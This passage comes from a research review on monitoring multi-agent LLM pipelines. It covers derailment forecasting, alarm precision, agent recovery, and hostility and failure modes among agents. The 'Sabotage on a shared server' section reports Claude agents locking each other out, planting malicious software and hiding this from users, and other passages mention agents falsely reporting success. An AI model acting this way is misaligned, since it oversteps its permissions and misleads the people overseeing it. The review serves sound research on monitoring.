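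Part of that gap could be a statistical artifact. The model raises an alarm at the first estimate above its threshold, which favors estimates that happen to be too high, and these tend to drop at the next message whatever the participants do. The volunteers never saw the estimates, so their alarms don't have this bias. A more direct comparison uses only the model's false alarms. Tension fell after 71.6% of them overall, and after 78.6% of those where a volunteer chose to wait. This difference is in the same direction as the gap, but it is modest.

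### Simulating ten replies before deciding

Kim and colleagues then built a rule that imitates this selective waiting. It leaves the forecaster alone and changes only what happens when the estimate crosses the threshold:

1. A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on Reddit conversations, writes ten possible next replies.
2. Gemma2 estimates the risk again after each simulated reply.
3. A reply counts as calm if the new estimate is no longer above the threshold.
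4. If more than seven of the ten replies are calm, the system waits for the real next message. Otherwise it raises the alarm.

With $c_k$ as the number of calm replies and $\tau$ as the number allowed before the system waits, the new rule is

$$g_k^{+} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(\text{derailment} \mid u_1, \dots, u_k) > T \text{ and } c_k \le \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $\tau = 7$ in the main experiment. When the real reply arrives, the system starts over. Waiting therefore only postpones the decision, but an alarm will follow only if the estimate is above the threshold again at some later message.

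In one Reddit thread, people argued about whether it was fair to call Leonardo DiCaprio's dating life creepy. One participant pointedly asked another whether people shouldn't be allowed to say so. The estimated risk rose to 0.65, high enough to raise an alarm, but the system waited because nine of the ten simulated replies were calm. After the real reply, the risk fell to 0.50. The questioner then explained that the question was sincere, and the thread stayed civil.

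The same rule failed in a thread about Christianity. One participant told another that a crude comment had contributed nothing. The risk was again 0.65 and nine of ten simulated replies were calm, so the system did not raise an alarm. The real reply was more polite but ended with a sarcastic jab, which none of the simulations had predicted. The risk dropped to 0.47 and then rose only to 0.53, below the threshold, so the system had no other chance to raise an alarm before someone posted a comment that moderators removed for hostility.

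### Is the simulation better than a stricter threshold?

On the full Reddit test set, selective deferral cut the false positive rate from 34.3% to 26.7% without changing accuracy. The table compares it with two simpler ways of raising fewer alarms.

| Rule | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% |
| Selective deferral | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
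| Random deferral | 69.4% | 69.0% | 30.2% |
| Stricter threshold | 70.0% | 66.8% | 26.7% |

Deferral leaves accuracy unchanged because it removes about as many correct alarms as false ones. In 1,000 conversations, half of which derail, it removes about 38 of each. The remaining correct alarms come almost as early as before, 3.8 messages ahead of the attack instead of 3.9.

Random deferral skips alarms at the same rate as the full system did on the training data, but without using the simulated replies. It loses nearly as much recall as the full system but removes only about half as many false alarms, so the simulations help identify when to wait.

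The stricter threshold is a tougher comparison. Kim and colleagues call it an oracle because they chose it using the test data, which nobody could do in practice. They set it to give the same false positive rate as deferral, so the two rules differ only in how many derailments they catch. Deferral catches 1.6 percentage points more, and its advantage in recall ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points across the nine settings of $\tau$ that they tried.

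So raising the threshold would also produce most of the drop in false alarms, and the simulations add a small but consistent improvement. The strictest setting, $\tau = 1$, has a false positive rate of 16.8% and a recall of 51.3%, close to the volunteers' results on their smaller sample. An operator can choose a threshold without retraining the forecaster. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, in which one alarm policy covers a range of preferences between accuracy and speed.

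On Wikipedia, deferral hardly helped. The false positive rate fell only from 36.7% to 35.3%, while recall fell from 75.4% to 71.6%. A stricter threshold did better on both measures, with a false positive rate of 33.5% and recall of 72.6%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to civility filtering in the Wikipedia data, which left few heated arguments that later calmed down.

If the agents in a pipeline are polite throughout, their messages will resemble the filtered Wikipedia discussions more than the Reddit ones, and there may be few moments of visible tension where the deferral rule could apply.

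### Escalation and repair in the next reply

On Reddit, when the system waited, estimated tension fell after the next reply 83.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% after the original model's alarms in general. Kim and colleagues compared the wording of the replies that followed the two decisions, using a looser setting of $\tau = 5$ to get more examples.

| After the system kept the alarm | After the system waited |
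|---|---|
| Blame: "the fact that you" | Softened claims: "would argue that" |
| Judging the person: "people like you" | Hypotheticals: "even if you" |
| Confrontational questions: "not sure why you" | Talking about wording: "use the word" |

The replies in the left column are about the other person, while those in the right column keep to the argument or treat the disagreement as a possible misunderstanding about words. Some phrases in the lists, such as "right to life", probably reflect a topic. With so many phrases to compare, some will also stand out by chance.

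The reviewer's line in the date-parsing log, "Please revise and resubmit", fits neither column because it doesn't blame the coder or repair anything.

### Most alarms are false when derailment is rare

All these results come from balanced data, and precision drops when derailment is rarer, as on the hypothetical forum described earlier. With $\pi$ as the base rate, $R$ as recall and $F$ as the false positive rate,

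$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) F}.$$

Suppose that 2% of runs derail and that the error rates measured on Reddit also hold for agents. With the original threshold,

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.761}{0.02 \times 0.761 + 0.98 \times 0.343} = \frac{0.0152}{0.3514} \approx 4.3\%.$$

With selective deferral,

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.684}{0.02 \times 0.684 + 0.98 \times 0.267} = \frac{0.0137}{0.2753} \approx 5.0\%.$$

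The next table applies the same arithmetic to a pipeline with 10,000 runs a day and adds a base rate of 10%.

| Base rate | Rule | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Original threshold | 152 | 3,361 | 4.3% |
| 2% | Selective deferral | 137 | 2,617 | 5.0% |
| 10% | Original threshold | 761 | 3,087 | 19.8% |
| 10% | Selective deferral | 684 | 2,403 | 22.2% |

Deferral offers a much better trade-off here than in the balanced data. At a 2% base rate, it removes 744 false alarms and 15 correct ones a day, or roughly 50 false alarms for each extra derailment missed. Deferral is worthwhile unless missing one derailment is worse than handling 50 false alarms.

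It still leaves 19 false alarms for every correct one. In the earlier experiment with conversation summaries, students needed 45 seconds to judge where each conversation was heading. At that speed, checking the 2,754 daily alarms would take 34 hours. People also lose patience with false alarms. Kim and colleagues report that 62% of users of one derailment tool called them a common issue.

At a 2% base rate and with recall unchanged, the false positive rate would have to fall to 1.4% for half the alarms to be real. The method from *E-valuator* could enforce that limit. It needs at least 213 successful runs to set the threshold with 95% confidence, which a busy pipeline could collect in an hour. But recall would drop sharply. It is already only about half in the strictest deferral setting, where the false positive rate is still twelve times too high.

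Detectors built for agents can also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector scored a hijacked run higher than a normal one 88% of the time, but at a 2% attack rate it raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct one.

Precision depended just as much on which normal runs were in the test, because the detectors more often flagged the ones that resembled attacks. A derailment monitor could raise similar false alarms in a pipeline with a critic agent, where many healthy runs would be full of objections.

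A monitor trained for its setting can do much better. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for runs in which an agent wrongly reports success. When it flagged the 10% of runs with the highest scores, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply a base rate of about 7%. At that base rate, a forecaster with the Reddit error rates and selective deferral would have a precision of about 16%.

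The assumption that error rates carry over is doubtful. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, calibrated a monitor on runs by one language model and then used it on another with matching tasks and tools. It raised false alarms in 75% of the healthy runs and ranked runs no better than chance. Recalibrating it on the new model's runs largely fixed the ranking. Performance could drop even more when a monitor moves from Reddit users to agents.

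### Do agents recover if a monitor waits?

Waiting makes sense only if some troubled runs recover on their own. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors made by agents using websites and desktop software. Without outside help, the agents corrected 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. Half of these recoveries took no more than two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively.

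On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. These results suggest that a short wait would avoid many unnecessary interventions, and that the right policy depends on the model. These were single agents, so the results don't show how often a group of agents recovers through its own discussion.

Duan and colleagues also trained a predictor, ReCoF, to distinguish errors that an agent will fix from those it won't, using at most the last five steps. It was right 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the agent's model, and caught 59% to 75% of the errors that went unfixed. But the errors had already been identified for ReCoF, and a live monitor would have to detect them first. Duan and colleagues also did not test whether intervening on these predictions improves results.

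### Replaying a run instead of imagining it

The deferral rule could make a stall worse. Suppose a forecaster did flag the date-parsing log after the third rejection. The simulator would probably write another courteous message reporting a revision, and Gemma2 would score it as calm. The system would then wait, and it could do the same every round while the coder kept guessing.

To forecast stalls, the monitor would have to judge whether the simulated replies show progress, not just whether they are calm. That is hard to do from invented text, because a language model can write that all tests pass whether or not the program handles the supplier's dates.

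An operator can instead save an agent run and let the real agents continue from that point several times. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) defines the value of a partial run as the probability that the agent succeeds when it resumes from there with its remaining budget. The share of continuations that succeed is an estimate of this value that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the messages.

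This estimate is rough with only a few continuations. Its standard error can be as high as $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ continuations, which is 0.25 for four and 0.16 for ten. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) resumed a network-repair agent four times from each of 102 saved states. All four attempts failed from 85 states, and all four succeeded from 16. A few continuations would usually be enough in such a setting, but they would also show that waiting seldom changes the outcome.

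Early alarms could save the most work, but checking them by replaying also takes the most GPU time, because more of the run remains. The same researchers generated 618 continuations per GPU-hour from late turns, but only 17.8 from the first three turns. At those rates, ten continuations would take about a minute of GPU time near the end of a run and 34 minutes near the start.

Simulated replies probably take much less compute, since the two models involved are small. Even so, in the 2% example at least 3,513 runs a day would reach a tense moment, requiring over 35,000 simulated replies and as many new risk estimates. If each simulated reply led to ten more, looking two steps ahead would take 110 replies per tense moment, and looking three steps ahead would take 1,110.

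An operator can hold a pipeline's next message until a simulation, a replay or a person has checked the run, whereas moderators can't pause an argument while they decide what to do. *RippleCP* (2026) measured an average of 4.4 seconds to save a coding agent's state and 9.7 seconds to restore it. The saved copies include files and the agent's transcript but not running processes, so some tools would need restarting.

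Restoring a run also doesn't undo its actions outside the pipeline. In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent buying a laptop for a school. The agent saves its state, gets approval, authorizes payment to one supplier, then returns to the saved state to compare another supplier. The payment authorization still stands, so a runtime that checked only the restored files could request a second approval or order from both suppliers.

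A monitor could therefore wait much longer before raising an alarm when agents are editing files in a workspace that an operator can restore than when their next step is a payment. The threshold rule doesn't account for this difference because its only input is the estimated risk.

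## Do AI agents turn hostile towards one another?

Whether a hostility monitor is worth running depends on how often agents turn on each other, because if they rarely do, nearly all of its alarms would be false. The largest records of agents talking among themselves come from Moltbook, a social network much like Reddit that opened in January 2026, where AI agents write the posts and comments and people can only watch. Moltbook is a poor stand-in for a pipeline because its agents have no joint task, but no experimenter prompted them to quarrel.

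### A month on Moltbook

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents through the network's first month, when they wrote about a million posts and three million comments. The researchers used an LLM judge, a language model that labels text in place of a human annotator, to mark a text as conflict only if the text insulted or confronted someone else. Disagreement alone did not count. This definition is close to the one for personal attacks that crowdworkers labeled on Wikipedia. The researchers labeled Reddit posts and comments the same way for comparison.

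Agents and people wrote hostile posts at similar rates, but people were much more hostile than agents in comments. Most hostile comments by agents got no reply, and most replies they did get were neutral.

Hostility still tended to come in clusters.

| How the exchange began | Share of what followed that was hostile |
|---|---|
| Civil post | 3.6% |
| Hostile post | 13.7% |
| Civil first comment | 11.1% |
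| Hostile first comment | 25.9% |

Feng and colleagues call this contagion. A hostile post is an informative but weak warning sign. If a hostile post has two comments, each with an independent 13.7% chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one is hostile is 26%, compared with 7% under a civil post. A monitor that raised an alarm at every hostile post would be wrong about three times out of four in threads that short.

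### Contagion, or a touchy subject?

Hostile posts may provoke hostile comments, but some topics could also attract both. *Conversations Gone Awry* matched conversations by topic, but Feng and colleagues did not, and hostility on Moltbook varies greatly by topic. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a 40-day study of the same network, classed 36% of political texts as insulting or harassing, compared with 0.5% of technical ones.

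The conflict labels are also uncertain. The judge saw each text without the post or comment it replied to, so it could miss an insult that is only clear in context. Feng and colleagues checked the judge's work in the part of their study on community norms, but report no check of its conflict labels. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of civil comments, more than half of the 3.6% would be mistakes. Random mistakes would not explain the increase after hostile posts, though, because they would affect both kinds of thread equally.

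The 11.1% is puzzling because it is three times the rate under civil posts. The likely reason is that the figures for first comments count only replies to those comments, and such replies are rare on Moltbook. Agents that answer each other may quarrel more than agents that only comment on posts, or the few threads with exchanges may be unusual in some other way. If answering each other does make agents more hostile, Moltbook's overall rate would underestimate hostility in pipelines, where agents answer each other all the time.

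### Silence is not restraint

Feng and colleagues interpret the missing replies as a preference for disengaging, which they call "cold-shouldering". But replies of any kind are rare on Moltbook. In the same data, two thirds of posts got no comments, and only 0.5% of conversations included a reply to a reply. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 86% of the threads with comments, no comment ever got a reply, and that 91% of authors never commented under their own posts. The missing replies would show restraint only if hostile comments got fewer replies than civil ones, and *MoltNet* does not compare the two.

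Much of this follows from how the agents run. Every 30 minutes, they fetch a checklist from Moltbook and follow its steps, which are to look at the feed and possibly comment or post. Until about March 1, the checklist didn't include checking for replies to their own posts. The site's instructions also included the line "be the friend who shows up", which could explain some of their politeness.

People influence the agents as well. A person sets up and verifies each agent, and Feng and colleagues cite work by Li (2026) that traced many of the network's viral episodes to humans. Some of the hostility may therefore originate with the agents' owners.

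The agents' behavior changed when their instructions changed. The March version of the checklist included an instruction not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Hostility may be just as sensitive to instructions, so an operator can't assume that Moltbook's hostility rates apply to a pipeline with different prompts.

The agents on Moltbook also rarely argued with one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier trained on human debates to check how each comment related to the text before it, and found no argumentative connection in 65% of cases and outright disagreement in only 0.01%. The human conversations in the derailment datasets usually involve people who disagree and keep replying to each other. Moltbook has few exchanges like that, so it offers few opportunities to see whether agents turn hostile when they disagree.

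Agents did object when something disrupted the network. On February 9, they published over 350,000 automated posts for creating digital tokens, 96% of that day's total. Feng and colleagues collected 886 posts discussing this flood in communities unrelated to tokens, of which 305 were complaints. One agent protested that there were "zero actual conversations" left. These complaints were about a real problem, but like a critic agent's objections, they could set off false alarms in a monitor designed to detect friction.

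### Harm without a quarrel

Moltbook was not harmless. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted 2.5 million posts and comments into five levels.

| Level | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral discussion | 39.2% |
| Edgy | Irony, exaggeration, mild provocation | 33.3% |
| Toxic | Insults, harassment, hate speech | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | Fear appeals, love-bombing, demands for obedience | 17.3% |
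| Malicious | Scams, privacy leaks, instructions for abuse | 7.2% |

Only the toxic level resembles the attacks that derailment forecasters predict, and at 3.1% it is close to the 3.6% in *MoltNet*. Manipulative and malicious texts together were eight times as common as toxic ones. A hostility forecaster would miss many of these texts, because a scam can be polite.

The shares are rough estimates. Two human experts labeled 44,376 posts. For the other texts, a model converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers gave it the label of the nearest cluster of labeled posts. This method may partly detect topic instead of tone, since it classed only 0.2% of political texts as safe, which seems too low.

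Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared comments with the posts above them. Only 29.8% of toxic comments were under toxic posts, while 61.0% of safe comments were under safe posts. They conclude that toxicity comes largely from commenters and depends less on the post. However, toxic posts are rare, so we would expect the first figure to be low. Judging by the overall shares, if agents placed their comments at random, about 3% of toxic comments would be under toxic posts and about 39% of safe comments under safe ones. The toxic figure is about ten times what chance would produce, and the safe figure about one and a half times. Most toxic comments appear under other kinds of posts, but toxic posts still attract far more than their share, which fits the clustering in *MoltNet*.

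Ten of the 30,528 agent authors wrote 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative and malicious texts, and the most prolific of them mostly repeated near-identical comments. Other agents did little to discourage these ten, giving them 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Because so few agents wrote so much of the harmful text, keeping a record of each agent's behavior could be more useful than forecasting whether each conversation will derail.

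### Are agents more civil in the same discussion?

Moltbook and Reddit differ in topics and structure, which could explain part of the gap in hostility. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) reduced this problem in *AI-human hybrid conversations* by giving agents real Reddit posts to discuss. In each simulation, agents running on GPT-5.2 wrote 15 comments under one of 120 posts, after reading 0 to 25 of the original human comments.

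The researchers scored the results with a toxicity classifier, on which higher numbers mean more hostile language. The human comments averaged 0.108 and the agents' comments 0.028. Other agents had personas that imitated groups of real Reddit users and came with sample comments to copy. These agents wrote comments of about the same length as people's, but their toxicity was only 0.035. Moltbook comments scored even lower, at 0.013, although the 485 Moltbook threads were about different posts.

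The experiment also tests more cleanly whether agents adopt the tone around them, because the post stayed the same. Agents without personas scored 0.012 higher after reading 25 human comments than after reading none, which closes about 15% of the gap between them and people. Agents with personas had an increase of the same size, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. These were ordinary Reddit comments, so a thread full of insults might have had a larger effect.

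The agents' comments were also more alike than people's. On a measure where 1 means that two comments have the same meaning, pairs of comments in a thread averaged 0.54 for agents without personas and 0.23 for people. In open discussion, at least, repetition seems to be a more common problem for agents than abuse.

These results suggest that spontaneous insults are rare. But none of the three studies covered agents doing a job together, and agents under pressure to finish something might behave differently.

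### When one agent is told to be rude

Even if abusive agents are rare, one could do enough damage to make a monitor worthwhile. *The High Cost of Incivility* (Mangold, 2025) measured how incivility affects the length of a debate. Two agents tried to convince each other on a controversial question, such as whether to ban gambling. The debate ended when one of them wrote "convinced" or when a third agent, the moderator, decided that they agreed.

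In the toxic versions, one randomly chosen debater had instructions to behave badly. A mildly toxic agent was sarcastic and smug, a moderately toxic one was condescending and rude, and a heavily toxic one was hostile and cruel. Llama 3.1 405B refused to play the heavily toxic role so often that Mangold dropped it from the analysis.

*Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026) repeated the experiment with two smaller models, running about 1,000 debates per condition. The table shows the average number of arguments before a debate ended and the increase over debates without a toxic agent.

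| Model | None | Mild | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9.5 | 11.5 (+22%) | 11.8 (+25%) | Too many refusals |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 7.7 | 10.9 (+42%) | 12.5 (+63%) | 13.4 (+74%) |
| Mistral 24B | 8.3 | 15.1 (+83%) | 13.1 (+58%) | 20.1 (+143%) |

For Mistral, the standard deviation of debate length rose from 3 arguments without toxicity to 16 with heavy toxicity, so some debates must have gone on far longer than 20 arguments. In the original experiment, Mangold observed that toxic agents drew their opponents into defensive loops, where they restated arguments, tried to calm things down and cleared up misunderstandings without moving the debate forward. Hostility and stalling can therefore occur together, as one agent spends its turns responding to the other's rudeness.

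Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that larger models may be more robust to toxicity. The results for mild toxicity fit this, but under moderate toxicity GPT-OSS slowed down slightly more than the much smaller Mistral. The three models also come from different developers, so they differ in many ways besides size.

The toxic agents usually won, convincing their opponents in 60% to 64% of debates with Llama and GPT-OSS and in about 75% with Mistral. This may be because an agent told to be contemptuous is less willing to write "convinced", rather than because its arguments are better. That reluctance would also make debates longer and leave the other agent to give in. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that extreme toxicity may backfire for GPT-OSS, but the win rates they cite for this compare the two sides of the debate, not toxic agents with civil ones.

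The win rates may be a bigger concern for a pipeline than the extra messages. If a reviewer can wear down a coder that is right, the run may end in apparent agreement on the wrong answer. Speaking order also mattered, as the agent that opened the debate won 58% to 69% of the time, depending on the model and side.

These debates can't show whether a forecaster would give useful warning, because the toxic agent had its instructions from the start and there was no initially civil conversation to derail. An ordinary toxicity classifier could probably have caught the heavily toxic agents at their first insult.

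### Rude teams can still write code

Agents in a pipeline usually have to deliver something, whereas a debate produces only agreement. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) tested whether this difference matters by giving the same hostile personality to teams doing three kinds of work. In coding, three agents wrote a program together. In research, five agents developed ideas through open discussion. In bargaining, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a product.

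The prompt described every agent in the team as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish", followed by similar adjectives. Psychologists use these words to measure low agreeableness, one of five broad personality traits. The baseline teams had no personality prompt.

An LLM judge then labeled parts of each message as questions, disagreements, suggestions or acknowledgments of another agent's contribution. With $c_Q$, $c_D$, $c_S$ and $c_A$ as the number of each, the researchers calculated

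$$\varphi = \frac{c_Q + c_D + c_S}{c_Q + c_D + c_S + c_A}.$$

When $\varphi$ is high, the agents keep questioning, objecting and proposing but seldom accept what another agent has offered. For GPT-4o teams in coding, the hostile prompt raised $\varphi$ from 0.44 to 0.93. Disagreements rose from almost none to 45% of all labels, while acknowledgments fell from 56% to 7%.

The next table shows task scores, with the baseline first and the hostile team second in each cell. Coding and research scores are the average number of milestones an LLM judge counted as reached. Bargaining scores are the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

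| Model | Coding | Research | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 31% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 → 9.5 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 37% → 1% |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 → 10.9 | 17.0 → 11.8 | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 → 8.8 | 9.7 → 5.8 | 18% → 0% |

Hostility hurt research in three of the four models. It also prevented almost all deals in every model but Grok-3, which made none in any condition. In coding, only Grok-3's decline was statistically significant. Keluskar and colleagues think hostility affects coding less because a program must follow the rules of its programming language however the agents treat one another. Research ideas have no such constraint, so their quality depends more on the discussion.

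The coding result is less reassuring than it appears because the experiment had only five coding tasks. Milestones fell by 13% for GPT-4o and 18% for DeepSeek, and an experiment that small could easily fail to confirm declines of that size. Some baselines also vary within the paper. For example, Claude's rate of agreement in bargaining is 31% in one table and 40% in another. All four models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may respond differently.

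Even so, tone predicted coding outcomes poorly. Across individual coding runs, the correlation between $\varphi$ and milestones was only −0.19, so $\varphi$ accounted for less than 4% of the variation. An LLM judge also rated the hostile teams' planning much lower, although most of these teams reached about as many milestones as before. A monitor that judged them by their discussion would have raised many alarms about runs that were going reasonably well.

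### Uncooperative agents that sound reasonable

It is just as easy to miss real hostility. In bargaining, the agents communicated through structured actions, such as making or accepting an offer, so there were few words to analyze. Hostile GPT-4o agents moved away from their opening offer in 90% of negotiations, compared with 95% for ordinary agents, but they accepted a deal in only 1%. To someone following the offers, the negotiation would have looked normal until it failed.

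DeepSeek's hostile teams were also less openly hostile than the other models' teams. Only 10% of their labels were disagreements, compared with about half for the other three models, while 77% were suggestions. The agents kept proposing ideas but hardly ever took up a teammate's. Their research milestones still fell by 40%. A monitor looking for attacks would have found little, but the drop in acknowledgments from 32% to 5% would have been visible in the messages.

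Keluskar and colleagues also tested a politer prompt, to check whether the models were reacting to the hostile wording or to the personality it described. This version called the agents candid, independent-minded and skeptical of consensus. GPT-4o teams recovered most of their research performance, reaching 8.9 milestones compared with 3.5 under the hostile prompt. Grok-3 and DeepSeek teams remained well below their baselines, at 12.4 and 6.1, even though the politer prompt produced almost no open disagreement in the messages the researchers classified.

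In a smaller test, the researchers gave the hostile prompt to only one agent in each team. GPT-4o teams reached 9.7 research milestones with that agent in the first position, close to their baseline of 10.5, but only 4.2 with it in the second. A Grok-3 coding team reached 7.1 milestones with one disagreeable agent in the second position, fewer than the 10.9 reached when every agent was disagreeable. The researchers call this a pilot, so the exact pattern may not hold. Still, the results suggest that whether blunt objections do harm can depend on which agent makes them, and a monitor that ignores who is speaking would miss that difference.

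### Sabotage on a shared server

Agents can also work against each other without exchanging messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model worked on one program. Each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched how the copies reacted to one another over four hours.

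According to VentureBeat's *Three Claude agents given conflicting orders sabotaged each other*, the agents mistook each other's interference for hostility and retaliated. They locked each other out of the system and planted malicious software. One reasoned that sabotage was necessary to prevent a larger outage. The agents did not tell their users what they had done.

Anthropic deliberately created this conflict by giving the agents incompatible tasks and full control of the shared machine. The experiment therefore shows what agents may do in such a situation, not how often it arises. Anthropic says behavior it saw in real use inspired the test, and it expects agents to encounter each other more often as they take on more work in shared codebases and markets. Two teams at a company could accidentally create a milder version of this conflict if each sent an agent to change the same code.

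When the trouble began, there were no messages between the agents for a forecaster to read. The agents presumably first noticed each other through unexplained changes to the program. To catch the sabotage, a monitor would have needed to see the commands they ran on the shared machine. Anyone who compared the three sets of instructions before the agents started could have seen the underlying conflict.

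Later, the agents' messages could even have been misleading. In one case the conflict ended in a truce, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript politely gave up control of the codebase. Kim and colleagues' deferral rule would probably treat such polite replies as calm, but two of the three users did not get the program they asked for.

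## How do agent collaborations fail while staying polite?

In most recorded failures of multi-agent systems, the agents repeat finished work, settle on a wrong answer, or edit a good one until it gets worse, all without quarreling and usually in polite language. Researchers have measured several of these failures separately, and the rates vary greatly with the task and the models.

### Fourteen failure modes

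The standard catalogue is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from experts' descriptions of what went wrong in 150 traces, or records of runs. Annotators then labeled the same traces independently and revised the definitions until their labels matched closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). An LLM judge applied the final definitions to 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems.

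| Category | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| System design | Stepping outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| System design | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| System design | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| System design | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
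| Between agents | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Between agents | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| Between agents | Withholding information | 0.9% |
| Between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification | Ending too early | 6.2% |
| Verification | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| Verification | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

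These are shares of all the failures found, not of runs, since one run can contain several.

MAST's middle category, "inter-agent misalignment", accounts for 32.3% of failures. That figure overstates the share caused by poor communication, because the category's largest mode is an agent acting against its own reasoning. The four modes that clearly concern the exchange of messages (restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input) make up about 12% of failures. Repeating finished steps and not recognizing when to stop account for another 28%. MAST classes these two as design problems, but a monitor would probably detect them as a stall.

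In one run, an agent handling phone functions did not tell its supervisor the required format for the login name. The supervisor did not ask, and they kept trying to log in until the task failed. The same two problems appear in the date-parsing log, where the reviewer withholds a failing row and the coder stops asking for one.

None of the 14 failure modes is hostility. The experts described failures in their own words before settling on labels, so frequent hostility would probably have become a category.

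The mix of failures also depends on how a system is built. MAST's traces come from agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context, and finds that three of MAST's failure modes don't occur there, including the most common one, repeated steps. Failing to ask for clarification becomes a bigger problem, presumably because an agent can't look up what its partner knows.

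### Agreeing too early

A newer taxonomy focuses on debates, in which agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks, including medical questions, financial calculations and coding. They analyzed the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer.

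Language models sorted the failures into a taxonomy of six categories, subdivided into more specific labels. To check the taxonomy, three annotators who had not seen it described what went wrong in each of 200 failed debates. Of the errors they identified, 93% fit one of the specific labels.

The researchers also labeled 500 debates that ended correctly, a comparison group that MAST's failure shares lack. The table shows how many debates of each kind contained a given error.

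| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure to recover from a mistake | 37% | 94% |
| Any failure in reaching consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Any coordination failure | 14% | 53% |
| Any reasoning failure | 35% | 35% |
| Any failure in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |

Reasoning mistakes were equally common in successful and failed debates, and 91% of the successful debates contained at least one error of some kind. The failed debates differed in that their mistakes remained uncorrected at the end of the discussion.

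Hindsight may explain part of the gap. The model that labeled the successful debates did not know how they had ended, whereas the summaries used to label the failed ones described them as failures. An agreement is also easier to call premature when the answer turned out to be wrong. Hindsight should have inflated the count of reasoning errors too, but it didn't.

Failures often start in the second round, when agents first see each other's answers. Individual reasoning errors then become less common and consensus errors more common. The initial majority tends to win. The published rates imply that a correct initial majority kept its answer about 91% of the time, while a wrong one switched to the right answer only 34% of the time. A correct minority failed to change the final answer in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%. On medical questions, however, about 61% of wrong majorities switched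 to the right answer.

Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly change the failure rate, and correct minorities were overruled by the majority more often. Letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

### Predicting errors one round ahead

Pitre and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict three of these errors before they began. They used 304 debates, half of which ended correctly. After each round, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, estimated whether the error would start in the next round. Its only inputs were how much the agents' answers disagreed, how often the answers changed, whether the group swung back and forth, and how confident the agents said they were. The inputs did not include the wording of the messages.

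In the table, the second and last columns are calculated from the published results.

| Error | Debates affected | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 44% | 69% | 60% | 36% |
| No recovery after a disagreement | 45% | 70% | 52% | 53% |
| No recovery after an "unknown" answer | 31% | 74% | 88% | 5% |

The third result is good, perhaps because an agent that answers "unknown" has already signaled a problem. The error rates for premature consensus are close to those of the best forecasters of derailment on Reddit. The predictor of failed recovery after a disagreement was right in 58% of debates, only slightly better than the 55% for a monitor that never raises an alarm.

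The paper's introduction describes the recall as very high, but the only detectors with recall close to 100% were some simple rules that raised alarms in nearly every debate. An LLM judge checking for premature consensus was right in 53% of debates, while never raising an alarm would have been right in 56%.

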